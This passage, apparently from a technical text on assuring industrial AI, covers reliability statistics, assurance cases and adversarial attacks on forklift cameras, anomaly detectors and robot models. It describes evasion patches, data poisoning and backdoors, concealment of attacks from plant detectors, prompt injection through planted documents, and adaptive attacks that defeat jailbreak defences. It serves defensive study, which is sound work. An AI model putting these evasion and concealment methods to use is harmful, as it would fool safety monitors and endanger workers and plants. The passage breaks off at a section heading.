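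The vessel's trip takes far less time to test than the forklift camera. The trip in Lundteigen's example may fail on at most one demand in 100. A technician can raise the pressure signal and watch the valve close 299 times, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a test. The result is good evidence about the logic but weaker evidence about the valve, which may stick after a year of standing still even if it never sticks during a day of constant use. At the weakest end of SIL 2, the forklift camera needs those 342 years, or 3.4 years with 100 trucks running day and night.

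### From "it passed" to "it will be safe here"

This arithmetic applies to a new site only if the tests resemble the site, the trials are independent, the system has not changed and nobody is choosing the inputs. Any of these conditions can fail even when the test report is accurate.

Dust is one way a site can differ from the tests. Suppose the forklift network misses 0.5 per cent of people in clear air and 20 per cent in dust, and 2 per cent of the test images are dusty.

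Test: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.89 per cent missed

The buyer runs a cement store where the air is dusty 60 per cent of the time.

Site: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 20 = 12.2 per cent missed

The miss rate at the site is nearly 14 times the rate in the test. A bigger test of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 images, the developer would know the test's miss rate of 0.89 per cent to within about 0.06 percentage points either way, but that rate would still be wrong for the cement store.

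Both places might satisfy a domain document that simply permits dust. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore treats a domain as a probability distribution, which includes how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are possible. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, so an assessor need not rely on one overall figure.

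Recalculating the miss rate for each site is the best reply to the objection that every site is different. The developer reports results for each condition, and the buyer measures how often each one occurs at the site. But the test must include enough images of the condition that matters. In a test of 1,000 images, only 20 would be dusty, and the network might miss four. Four misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 to 44 per cent in dust, which puts the cement store's overall miss rate between roughly 4 and 26 per cent. The recalculation also assumes that cement dust affects the network as the test's dust did, which can be checked only with images from the store.

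Trials are most obviously not independent when developers count each video frame as a trial. At 30 frames a second, a camera collects 300 images in ten seconds, perhaps all of one person walking past. Counting crossings is better, but one person's crossings can also be alike. Suppose 12 workers each cross 250 times and the system detects them every time. That makes 3,000 crossings, but each worker has the same build, walk and jacket throughout. As a rough guide, survey statisticians divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how alike one person's trials are. If *r* is 0.1, the 3,000 crossings are equivalent to about 116 independent ones. They support a miss rate below about 2.5 per cent, not the 0.1 per cent that a simple count suggests.

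Failures can also come in runs, as when a sudden change in conditions makes a vehicle err several times in a row. Salako and Zhao model this by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous trial failed. They find cases in which a system with a few failures deserves more confidence than one with none. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a perfect record could reflect a long run of easy conditions. Assuming that trials are independent does not always make a claim too optimistic, and they identify conditions where it does little harm. The practical remedy is to spread trials over many people, days and aisles.

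The forklift's supplier may also improve the network after the test. A software fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that running the repaired program for a long time without failures seems to be the only way to become highly confident in a fix. A supplier can freeze the version during the test and then rerun all its stored tests on every update, which catches many mistakes with little effort. But after a neural network is retrained, the site trials need repeating too.

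The last premise is that nobody is trying to fool the camera. The miss rate is an average over images that arrive by chance. Someone who finds one jacket pattern that the network misses can wear it every day, and for that person the miss rate may be close to 100 per cent. The owner of a locked warehouse with trusted staff can reasonably accept the premise, but at other sites random trials can't replace attack testing.

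### How far testing can go

Two papers from 1993 explain how soon reliability requirements become too strict to verify by testing. Designers of aircraft computers face requirements such as one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, calculates that a single computer with that failure rate would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average to appear.

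They also consider whether testers could repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. From data on six programs, they estimate that finding just the last fault that kept a program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing them improves reliability little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

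Having several separately written programs vote on each output does not avoid the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably still show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

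Littlewood and Strigini approach the limit from the other side. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will survive a further *t* hours as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A year without failure thus gives even odds of another year without failure. For 95 per cent assurance, the future period *t* can be only one nineteenth of the failure-free period *t*₀, so it takes nineteen days without failure to be 95 per cent sure of one more.

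Statistical testing still has uses despite these results. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their aircraft target needs only 16 days of testing. The vessel's trip logic comes close to this case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, though its guidance states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

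How reliable anyone can show a system to be depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Other writers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, they deny having set one and call it absurd to think the same limits apply to every system.

### Making each trial count for more

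Importance sampling tests rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur on site, then weights the failures to correct for this. If a situation makes up a share *P* of cases on site and a share *Q* of cases in the test, each failure in it counts as *P*/*Q* of a failure.

Suppose one crossing in 10,000 involves someone lying on the floor. The developer runs 1,000 simulated crossings, half of them with a person lying down, and the network misses ten of those 500 people. Each miss is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate of such misses is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two per million crossings. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about five million crossings to see ten such misses.

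This does reduce the testing needed, but the developer has to supply the one-in-10,000 figure. If people on site lie down ten times as often as that, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods of this kind usually need detailed data or a validated simulation. These methods also concentrate on dangers that someone has already thought of.

Prior evidence is anything that supports confidence before the test, such as careful design or a record with similar products. Bayesian statistics combines it with the test results, but ordinarily an assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few such judgements and then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits them. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022)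 gives an example from driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death. Prior evidence can reduce this to 69 million, but only if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver.

Such confidence could come from a development method's record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded on all *n* previous products. Without other knowledge, the expected chance of success on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes give a 90 per cent chance. Each success must itself be a product proven to that standard, and few developers have eight of them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the learned system with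 safety subsystems that use no machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods and so justify stronger prior beliefs. The vessel's trip is such a subsystem, but the forklift has nothing similar.

Experience at one site is also prior evidence for another, though it counts for less than experience at the new site. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor starts 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would,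 and further winter driving adds less and less. The calculation needs some reason to think that the new conditions are no worse, so it would be of little use for a forklift moving from a clean warehouse to the cement store.

### Starting small

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a system, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. Staged deployment eases this problem by limiting how much use is authorised at a time.

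Bishop and colleagues quantify this with an example that suits a factory or a mine. Five vehicles operate for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without an accident. Before they started, the assessor was 92 per cent sure that the vehicles had no design fault that could cause one. Even under the least favourable assumptions about the remaining 8 per cent, the assessor can now be about 95 per cent confident that there will be no accident in the next 600 vehicle-months, five times the past operation.

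With five vehicles, 600 vehicle-months last ten years. If ten more vehicles join each month, they last about ten months. The owner can keep a longer margin, never less than about 15 months, by adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that. Each month of operation without an accident supports more future operation.

Most of the 95 per cent comes from the 92 per cent belief, which nobody could honestly hold about a forklift camera already known to miss some people. Bishop and colleagues say that the method extends to systems whose failure probability is small but not zero, though the assessor still needs grounds for believing that it is small. If that belief is wrong, the people working near the first trucks will be at risk, which is a good reason to start in aisles where few people walk.

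### Assurance cases

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its makers start from a main claim, such as "this forklift will not hit people in this warehouse more often than the owner accepts", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Some methods also require them to list defeaters, which are statements that would undermine a claim if true. Part of a case for the forklift might look like this.

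| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network detects people in this warehouse's conditions | Results for each condition, weighted by a site survey | The survey missed the weekly sweeping |
| The truck stops in time after a detection | Timing tests and braking trials at full speed | Someone raises the speed limit |
| The trucks run the version that passed | Version record from each truck | The supplier updates trucks remotely |

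A missing premise is much easier to notice in an argument laid out like this than in a folder of test reports. Bishop and colleagues explain that Britain's nuclear regulator asks for safety arguments with two "legs". One covers the quality of the development work, and the other consists of independent checks, including statistical testing. The overall argument can then still hold if one leg has a weakness.

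A well-organised argument can still be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments failed badly. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses are often wrong even when the people who make them are honest.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating doubt about a reliability claim mathematically, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in ten million demands. If the system fails once in 100 demands whenever that claim is wrong, the overall probability of failure is about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. Further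 analysis that strengthened the claim to once in a hundred million would barely change this result, whereas evidence that halved the assessor's doubt would halve the risk.

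## Adversarial attacks and what passing an attack test establishes

Failure rates from ordinary testing apply only when nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or components to make it err. How well a system withstands an attack depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who could change every pixel of a forklift camera's image could replace it with a picture of an empty aisle, and no network could detect a person standing there. Engineers therefore start with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

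The attacker might want the forklift's network to miss a person in the aisle. They know which camera the truck carries but have never seen the network's parameters. They can fix one printed sheet, at most 40 centimetres square, to a vest or a rack, but cannot touch the truck. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sets out a similar threat model for robots, in which the attacker can place one patch in the robot's view but cannot alter the model, its training data, the robot's state or its written instruction.

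### How an attack differs from dust and from a break-in

Dust, vibration and electrical noise also change a model's inputs, but these changes aren't chosen to cause a mistake. Changes chosen by an attacker can have a much larger effect than random ones of the same size. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If random noise moves every number up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 4. An attacker who knows the weights can move each number in whichever direction pushes the total the same way, so the total shifts by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505.

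Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they often respond to small changes in an image enough like a sum that the same thing happens. A network can therefore cope with visible noise and still fail on a change too faint for a person to notice.

An ordinary software intrusion is a different kind of attack, because the intruder does not need to fool the neural network. Someone who logs in to the truck's computer can switch off the braking program. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data and leaves such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. Some attacks combine the two. To feed false readings to the vessel's controller, for example, an attacker will usually have to get into the plant's network first. An attack with a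 printed sheet needs no break-in, so passwords and software updates do not stop it.

### The main types of attack

The NIST taxonomy separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model, and need not cause the model to make mistakes. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gives a language model text that makes it depart from its instructions, either by entering the text directly or by planting it in a document the model will read.

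| Attack | Forklift camera | Vessel controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | A printed pattern on a vest hides the wearer | False temperature readings lead the controller to raise the feed |
| Poisoning | Someone labels pictures of people in one kind of jacket "no person" before training | Someone alters the plant records used for the next retraining |
| Privacy | Someone recovers images of staff, or copies the network by recording its answers | A competitor infers how the plant runs its process |
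| Prompt injection | None on the network itself, but a language model that schedules the trucks could obey text in a delivery note | None on the controller itself, but a language model that advises operators could obey text in a maintenance report |

A privacy attack leaves the brakes working, but an attacker who uses one to copy the network can practise evasion on the copy. Poisoning can be hard to notice when it installs a backdoor, a learned response to a particular trigger. The network works normally until the trigger appears, so it can pass every test on held-out images. Vassilev and colleagues mention face recognition systems with backdoors that sunglasses or earrings trigger.

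Plant equipment drifts, so operators often retrain anomaly detectors on recent readings, which also exposes the detectors to data poisoning. An attacker who corrupts some sensors while those readings are being collected can teach the detector that a later attack is normal.

Attackers may also try to cause a loss of service. Some inputs make a neural network take much longer to compute its answer, and on a moving truck a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. A pattern that makes the truck brake when nobody is there does no direct harm, but staff who are tired of false stops may turn the system off.

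### Searching for the worst input

Let *f* be the model and *L* the loss, its error score, with *x* the input and *y* the correct output as before. Let δ be a change to the input and Δ the set of changes that the threat model allows. The attacker wants the value of δ that gives

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ

Ordinary testing averages the loss over unmodified inputs, while attack testing looks for the allowed change to each input that increases the loss most. Finding that worst change exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so attackers search for one that is bad enough.

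A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each pixel. They shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. They can try changes and keep those that help, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Anyone who can buy the same forklift can query its model for as long as they like. A black-box attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute model of their own and use it on the target, because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes.

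A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and on creased cloth, so its designer maximises the average loss over many simulated views rather than the loss on one image. Researchers have used such methods to make spectacle frames that defeat face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a person holding a printed square in front of their body could go undetected by YOLOv2, then a popular object detector. This is close to the forklift's situation, but the result is for one older network and may not hold for the one the truck uses.

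### Attacks on detectors in water plants

Most industrial experiments concern anomaly detectors, which learn a plant's normal readings and raise an alarm when new readings do not fit. One common kind compresses each set of readings and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained only on normal data, it reconstructs abnormal readings badly, and a large reconstruction error sets off the alarm.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a reconstruction-based detector using data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The data cover 15 physical attacks over two days, with readings from 82 sensors. The researchers altered readings to hide those attacks and measured recall, the share of attack readings the detector flagged.

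| What the attacker knows | Readings altered | Recall, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No concealment | None | 68 |
| The detector in full | 4 of 82 | 12 |
| The detector in full | Any of the 82 | 7 |
| Normal readings from the whole plant, but not the detector | Those from one controller | 36 |
| Normal readings from one controller only | Those from one controller | 45 |
| Normal readings from the whole plant, but not the detector | Any of the 82 | 31 |

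An attacker with full knowledge of the detector did more damage by manipulating four sensors than an attacker without that knowledge did by manipulating all 82. The black-box attacker was not allowed to query the detector, because in a real plant each failed attempt might raise the alarm.

Replaying old, normal readings is simpler still. On a second, simulated water network with 43 sensors, replaying old readings from every sensor cut the detector's recall from 60 per cent to zero. Replaying them from fewer than 95 per cent of the sensors set off more alarms than leaving the attack unconcealed, because the old readings did not match the live ones. The researchers also tried their attacks on the running testbed, where the detector caught most of five manipulations when they were unconcealed and none when they were concealed. This trial used simulated false readings and assumed that the attacker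 already controlled every sensor, so it shows that the calculation is fast enough for live use but not that an intruder could gain that control.

Other experiments suggest the same. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Zizzo and colleagues on another testbed, the water treatment system SWaT. They hid real attacks by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors. The 2026 paper also describes an attack that leaves every value intact and changes only the arrival times of messages. A test that only lets the attacker falsify values would not cover this attack.

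In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing testbed with industrial controllers and network equipment. They trained an attacking program to wear out the equipment and spoil the product without setting off any of five kinds of neural-network detector. When the program had no knowledge of the detectors, it reduced their recall by 17 to 28 per cent. The reduction was 29 to 69 per cent with partial knowledge and reached 99.95 per cent with full knowledge. A supplier could make the same detectors look much more robust by quoting only the first result.

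Results also transfer poorly between plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applied the same disturbances to a simulated chemical process and to records from a real sodium loop. It set 11 detectors to allow about three false alarms a day, assuming one decision every 30 seconds. On the simulator, the best classical statistical detector flagged essentially every disturbed reading for six of the seven disturbances. On the sodium loop, it flagged only 6 per cent of the readings disturbed by an induced flow oscillation, compared with 100 per cent on the simulator. The neural detectors did worst on the sodium loop, flagging at most 12 per cent of the readings in any disturbance.

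None of the detectors that Blakely could score at this alarm rate caught replay in either process. One process is simulated and the other is real, but they also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the drop. Blakely also did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors, and an attacker who did would probably be harder to catch.

Corrupting a small share of the training data can badly weaken some anomaly detectors. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added recorded attacks to the SWaT data given to 11 detectors as examples of normal operation. They measured performance by F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector that did best on clean data, a neural network, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when the added readings made up 1 per cent of the training data. Principal component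 analysis, a much simpler method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.045, even at 10 per cent.

Poisoning did the most damage to methods that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, which makes sense because an attack looks ordinary once a similar one is in the data. The experiment may exaggerate the effect for these methods, because it split the records at random and could have put readings taken seconds apart in the same attack into both training and test data. It may also understate the harm from poisoning, because the researchers did not optimise the poison and set the alarm thresholds with clean data that a victim might not have.

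### Printed patches and robots

The largest reported losses come from camera-guided robotic foundation models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch optimised on one model and then shown to others in simulation. The success rate fell from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent for a model trained on all four sets of tasks, and from 97 to 43.5 per cent for versions tuned separately for each set. A patch optimised on a model that had learned from real-world robot data instead of the simulated tasks did less damage, and the model trained on all four sets still succeeded 40.25 per cent of the time. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, found that an attacker who sees only the start of a robot's run can still reduce its success rate, both in simulation and on real robots.

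Any strange object in view might disrupt a robot, so these losses need a control. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a 25-centimetre square under an object that the simulated robot had to handle, and compared optimised patterns with a random one as the control. They developed their own patch on the FastWAM model, then tested it on LaWAM without using any information from LaWAM. They also tested the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch*. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

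| Model | No patch | Random pattern | 2025 method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 81.0 | 36.8 |

On FastWAM, a random pattern caused more than half as much loss as the new method, so much of the damage may come from having an unfamiliar square on the table. On LaWAM, the random pattern caused only about a tenth as much loss as the new method. The LaWAM results also show how quickly an attack test can go out of date. A developer who tested that model with the 2025 method would have seen it complete 81 per cent of its tasks and might have called it fairly robust.

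The patch results are more relevant to robots that factories may buy in the future than to those on most production lines today, because the kind of model attacked fell far short in the assessment by Kube and colleagues.

### Running an attack test

A tester starts by writing down the threat model, because nobody can compare two results without knowing what each attacker could do. The threat model should include crude methods as well as optimised ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial fraud detector could not confidently classify. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. For the forklift, the equivalent might be tape over part of the lens or a coat hung in front of a person.

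The test should then attack the whole system, including the sensors and whatever processes their data before and after the model. Exposure control, image compression and resizing can destroy a delicate adversarial pattern. The braking logic can matter even more. Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres per second, needs 2 metres to stop, and could first detect a person at 10 metres. It then has four seconds to detect them, or 120 images at 30 a second. If a patch makes the network miss the person in 95 per cent of images, the network still detects them in about six, and the braking logic determines whether that is enough to stop the truck.

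If one detection is enough to trigger the brake, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all 120 images is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, so the truck nearly always stops. But the supplier may require three detections in a row, to avoid braking for reflections. The chance of getting three in a row is only about 1.4 per cent, so the truck would nearly always hit the person. A test of the network alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the patch and the network are the same in both. In practice, misses in neighbouring frames are not independent, so the tester has to push a dummy into the truck's path to find out whether it stops.

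If the system has a defence, it should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Attackers may learn how a product works from a manual, a former employee or a unit they have bought. Even if they don't, a test that assumes they are ignorant of the defence can't show whether it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

Finally, the tester reports how often the attack succeeded for a given level of attacker resources, such as the size of a patch, the number of sensors or share of training data the attacker can alter, or the number of queries. "The truck failed to stop in 2 of 50 runs with a 20-centimetre patch and 31 of 50 with a 40-centimetre one" would be more useful to a buyer than "robust to adversarial patches", which omits both the patch size and the failure rate.

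Varying the budget also helps catch a badly run test. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so it should not reduce the attacker's success. An attacker who may change the entire image should succeed every time. If either expectation fails, the attack's search is weak, and a low success rate at small budgets is little evidence that the model is robust.

### Why published defences kept failing

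Many defences looked strong because their designers had tested them against attacks that those defences happened to disable. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show a gradient-based attacker how to change the image. A slightly larger change can still cross a rounding boundary and fool the network. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, then tests the altered image on the real system.

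In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. They completely broke six of the seven that depended on hiding the gradient, and partly broke the seventh. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner also bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences with attacks adapted to each.

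The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Pasikhani and colleagues' 2026 mixing-testbed results are a milder industrial parallel, since the same detectors looked tolerable or useless depending on what the attacker knew.

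Despite these failures, a defence that a research team could break in a week may well stop an attacker who has little time and no copy of the system. A supplier who relies on attackers having these limits should say so in the threat model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. During training, developers repeatedly attack the current version of the model and teach it the correct answers for the altered inputs. In symbols, they choose the parameters θ that solve

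min over θ of the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over δ in Δ ]

where the average runs over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before, which makes training expensive because the developers have to approximate it again and again. Vassilev and colleagues add that the resulting models usually do worse on ordinary inputs.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. Its best-known task uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported a model that classified about 74 per cent of the pictures correctly under attack and well over 90 per cent without one. They estimated that larger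 models and more data would eventually raise accuracy under attack to about 90 per cent, and that human accuracy would also level off near there because some of the altered pictures no longer look like their original class.

That is real progress against a narrow threat. A model trained to withstand faint changes across a whole image has not been trained on a bright printed square, which changes a few pixels a great deal. Developers of industrial detectors have begun to train them on attacks more relevant to their own systems. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) uses altered recordings of attacks on SWaT for training, and Pasikhani and colleagues reuse their attacking program to harden the detectors it had fooled. Such training gives no assurance against kinds of attack that the developers left out.

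### Formal verification

An attack test can find a bad input, but it can't prove that none exists. Formal verification aims to prove that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. For the vessel, engineers might try to prove that the controller never sets a feed above 8 tonnes an hour when the pressure reading is over 9 bar, for any combination of other readings within their normal ranges.

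An exact method works through the network piece by piece. In many networks, each artificial neuron either passes on a positive input (on) or outputs zero (off). Once the method fixes which neurons are on, the remaining calculation is linear. But 30 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰ on-off combinations, more than a billion, and a camera network has far more than 30 neurons.

Approximate methods avoid the explosion by calculating limits that are guaranteed to contain the true output but may be too wide. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on *x*, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0. A method that tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, can only place the difference between −1 and 1. If the safe limit is 0.5, the method cannot prove that this network is safe, even though it is. When such a method does produce a proof, the proof is sound.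 The excess width tends to build up from layer to layer, so these methods succeed less often on deeper networks.

Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, recommend that companies try verification first, turn to attacks if the model is too large or has too many inputs, and harden the model if the attacks succeed. That order suits a small controller with a handful of inputs. For the forklift's network, verification would probably work only for tiny changes to individual images, so attacks are the better place to start. There is also no formula for the set of all images that contain a person, so nobody can state mathematically the property the warehouse needs.

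The proof for the vessel also has a gap, because it covers the pressure reading rather than the actual pressure. If an attacker makes the transmitter report 8 bar when the vessel is at 9.5 bar, the controller may set a higher feed without violating the property that the engineers proved.

### Randomised smoothing, with one certificate worked out

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks too large to verify directly. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each and takes the network's most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Cohen and colleagues worked out how large a change the majority is certain to survive:

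R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. *R* is a radius in L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image.

Suppose the noise is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the probability is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. No change with an L2 size below 1.16 can alter the smoothed answer.

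The certified radius is very small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, which gives an L2 size of √3, or 1.73, already outside the certificate. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over the image can stay within the radius only by changing each number by 0.003 or less, which is under one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A printed patch that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their numbers by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 43, so the certificate does not cover it.

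The guarantee also requires a lot of computation, because the system has to estimate *p* by sampling. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, the network must give the same answer on 299 noisy copies of an image to establish with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. At 30 images a second, the forklift would have to run its network almost 9,000 times a second. Noise of 0.5 also makes pictures hard to recognise, so the network loses accuracy even after training on noisy images.

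The best known of the other certificates for patches, PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), covers different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. It certified correct answers on about 62 per cent of a standard set of photographs, for a square patch placed anywhere in the image and covering up to 2 per cent of it. Someone standing close to a forklift could easily wear a patch that fills more of the image than that. The result also applies to naming the main object in a photograph, not to finding every person in a warehouse.

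### What a pass proves

An attack test can prove that a system has a weakness, but if the attack fails, the system may still have one that a different search or a larger budget could find. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack fools it on 200 of those. At most 750 images are safe under the threat model. If a verifier proves 400 of them safe, the true number is between 400 and 750. Better attacks and verifiers can narrow this range. Most industrial attack tests give only the upper limit, which suppliers often quote as the true number.

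A system that survives 299 attack attempts could still fail every time against an attacker who thinks of something new, so the statistics of clean trials don't help with adversarial attacks. A pass is the strongest evidence when the attackers were skilled, knew the defence, had plenty of time and had already broken similar systems. It also goes out of date faster than other test results, because new attacks appear even when the system stays the same.

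There is only weak evidence that hardening a system against adversarial attacks also helps it cope with dust, winter or new buildings. Taori and colleagues' *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. Yin and colleagues' *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training helped with fine-grained disturbances such as noise, but made classifiers worse in fog or low contrast. Adversarial training might therefore make a camera system less reliable in a dusty warehouse.

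Failing an attack test is an equally poor guide to ordinary performance. FastWAM and LaWAM scored within five points of each other under Liu and colleagues' new patch, but with a random pattern in the same place, LaWAM completed 92 per cent of its tasks and FastWAM only 62 per cent. A factory with trusted staff and cluttered benches would have good reason to prefer LaWAM, but only the random-pattern control would show this.

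## Detecting in operation that the system has left its tested conditions

A warehouse can change soon after its forklift's camera system passes all its tests. A runtime monitor watches an AI system in operation and signals when it should not be trusted. On the forklift, this might be a light sensor that warns when the light in an aisle falls below 100 lux, or a program that compares each camera image with the training images. The monitor usually can't check the system's answers directly, because nobody on site is labelling the images. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs or in the mix of outputs as substitutes for accuracy. These substitutes are imperfect, because a system can fail on familiar inputs and can also be right about unfamiliar ones.

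### Three kinds of monitor

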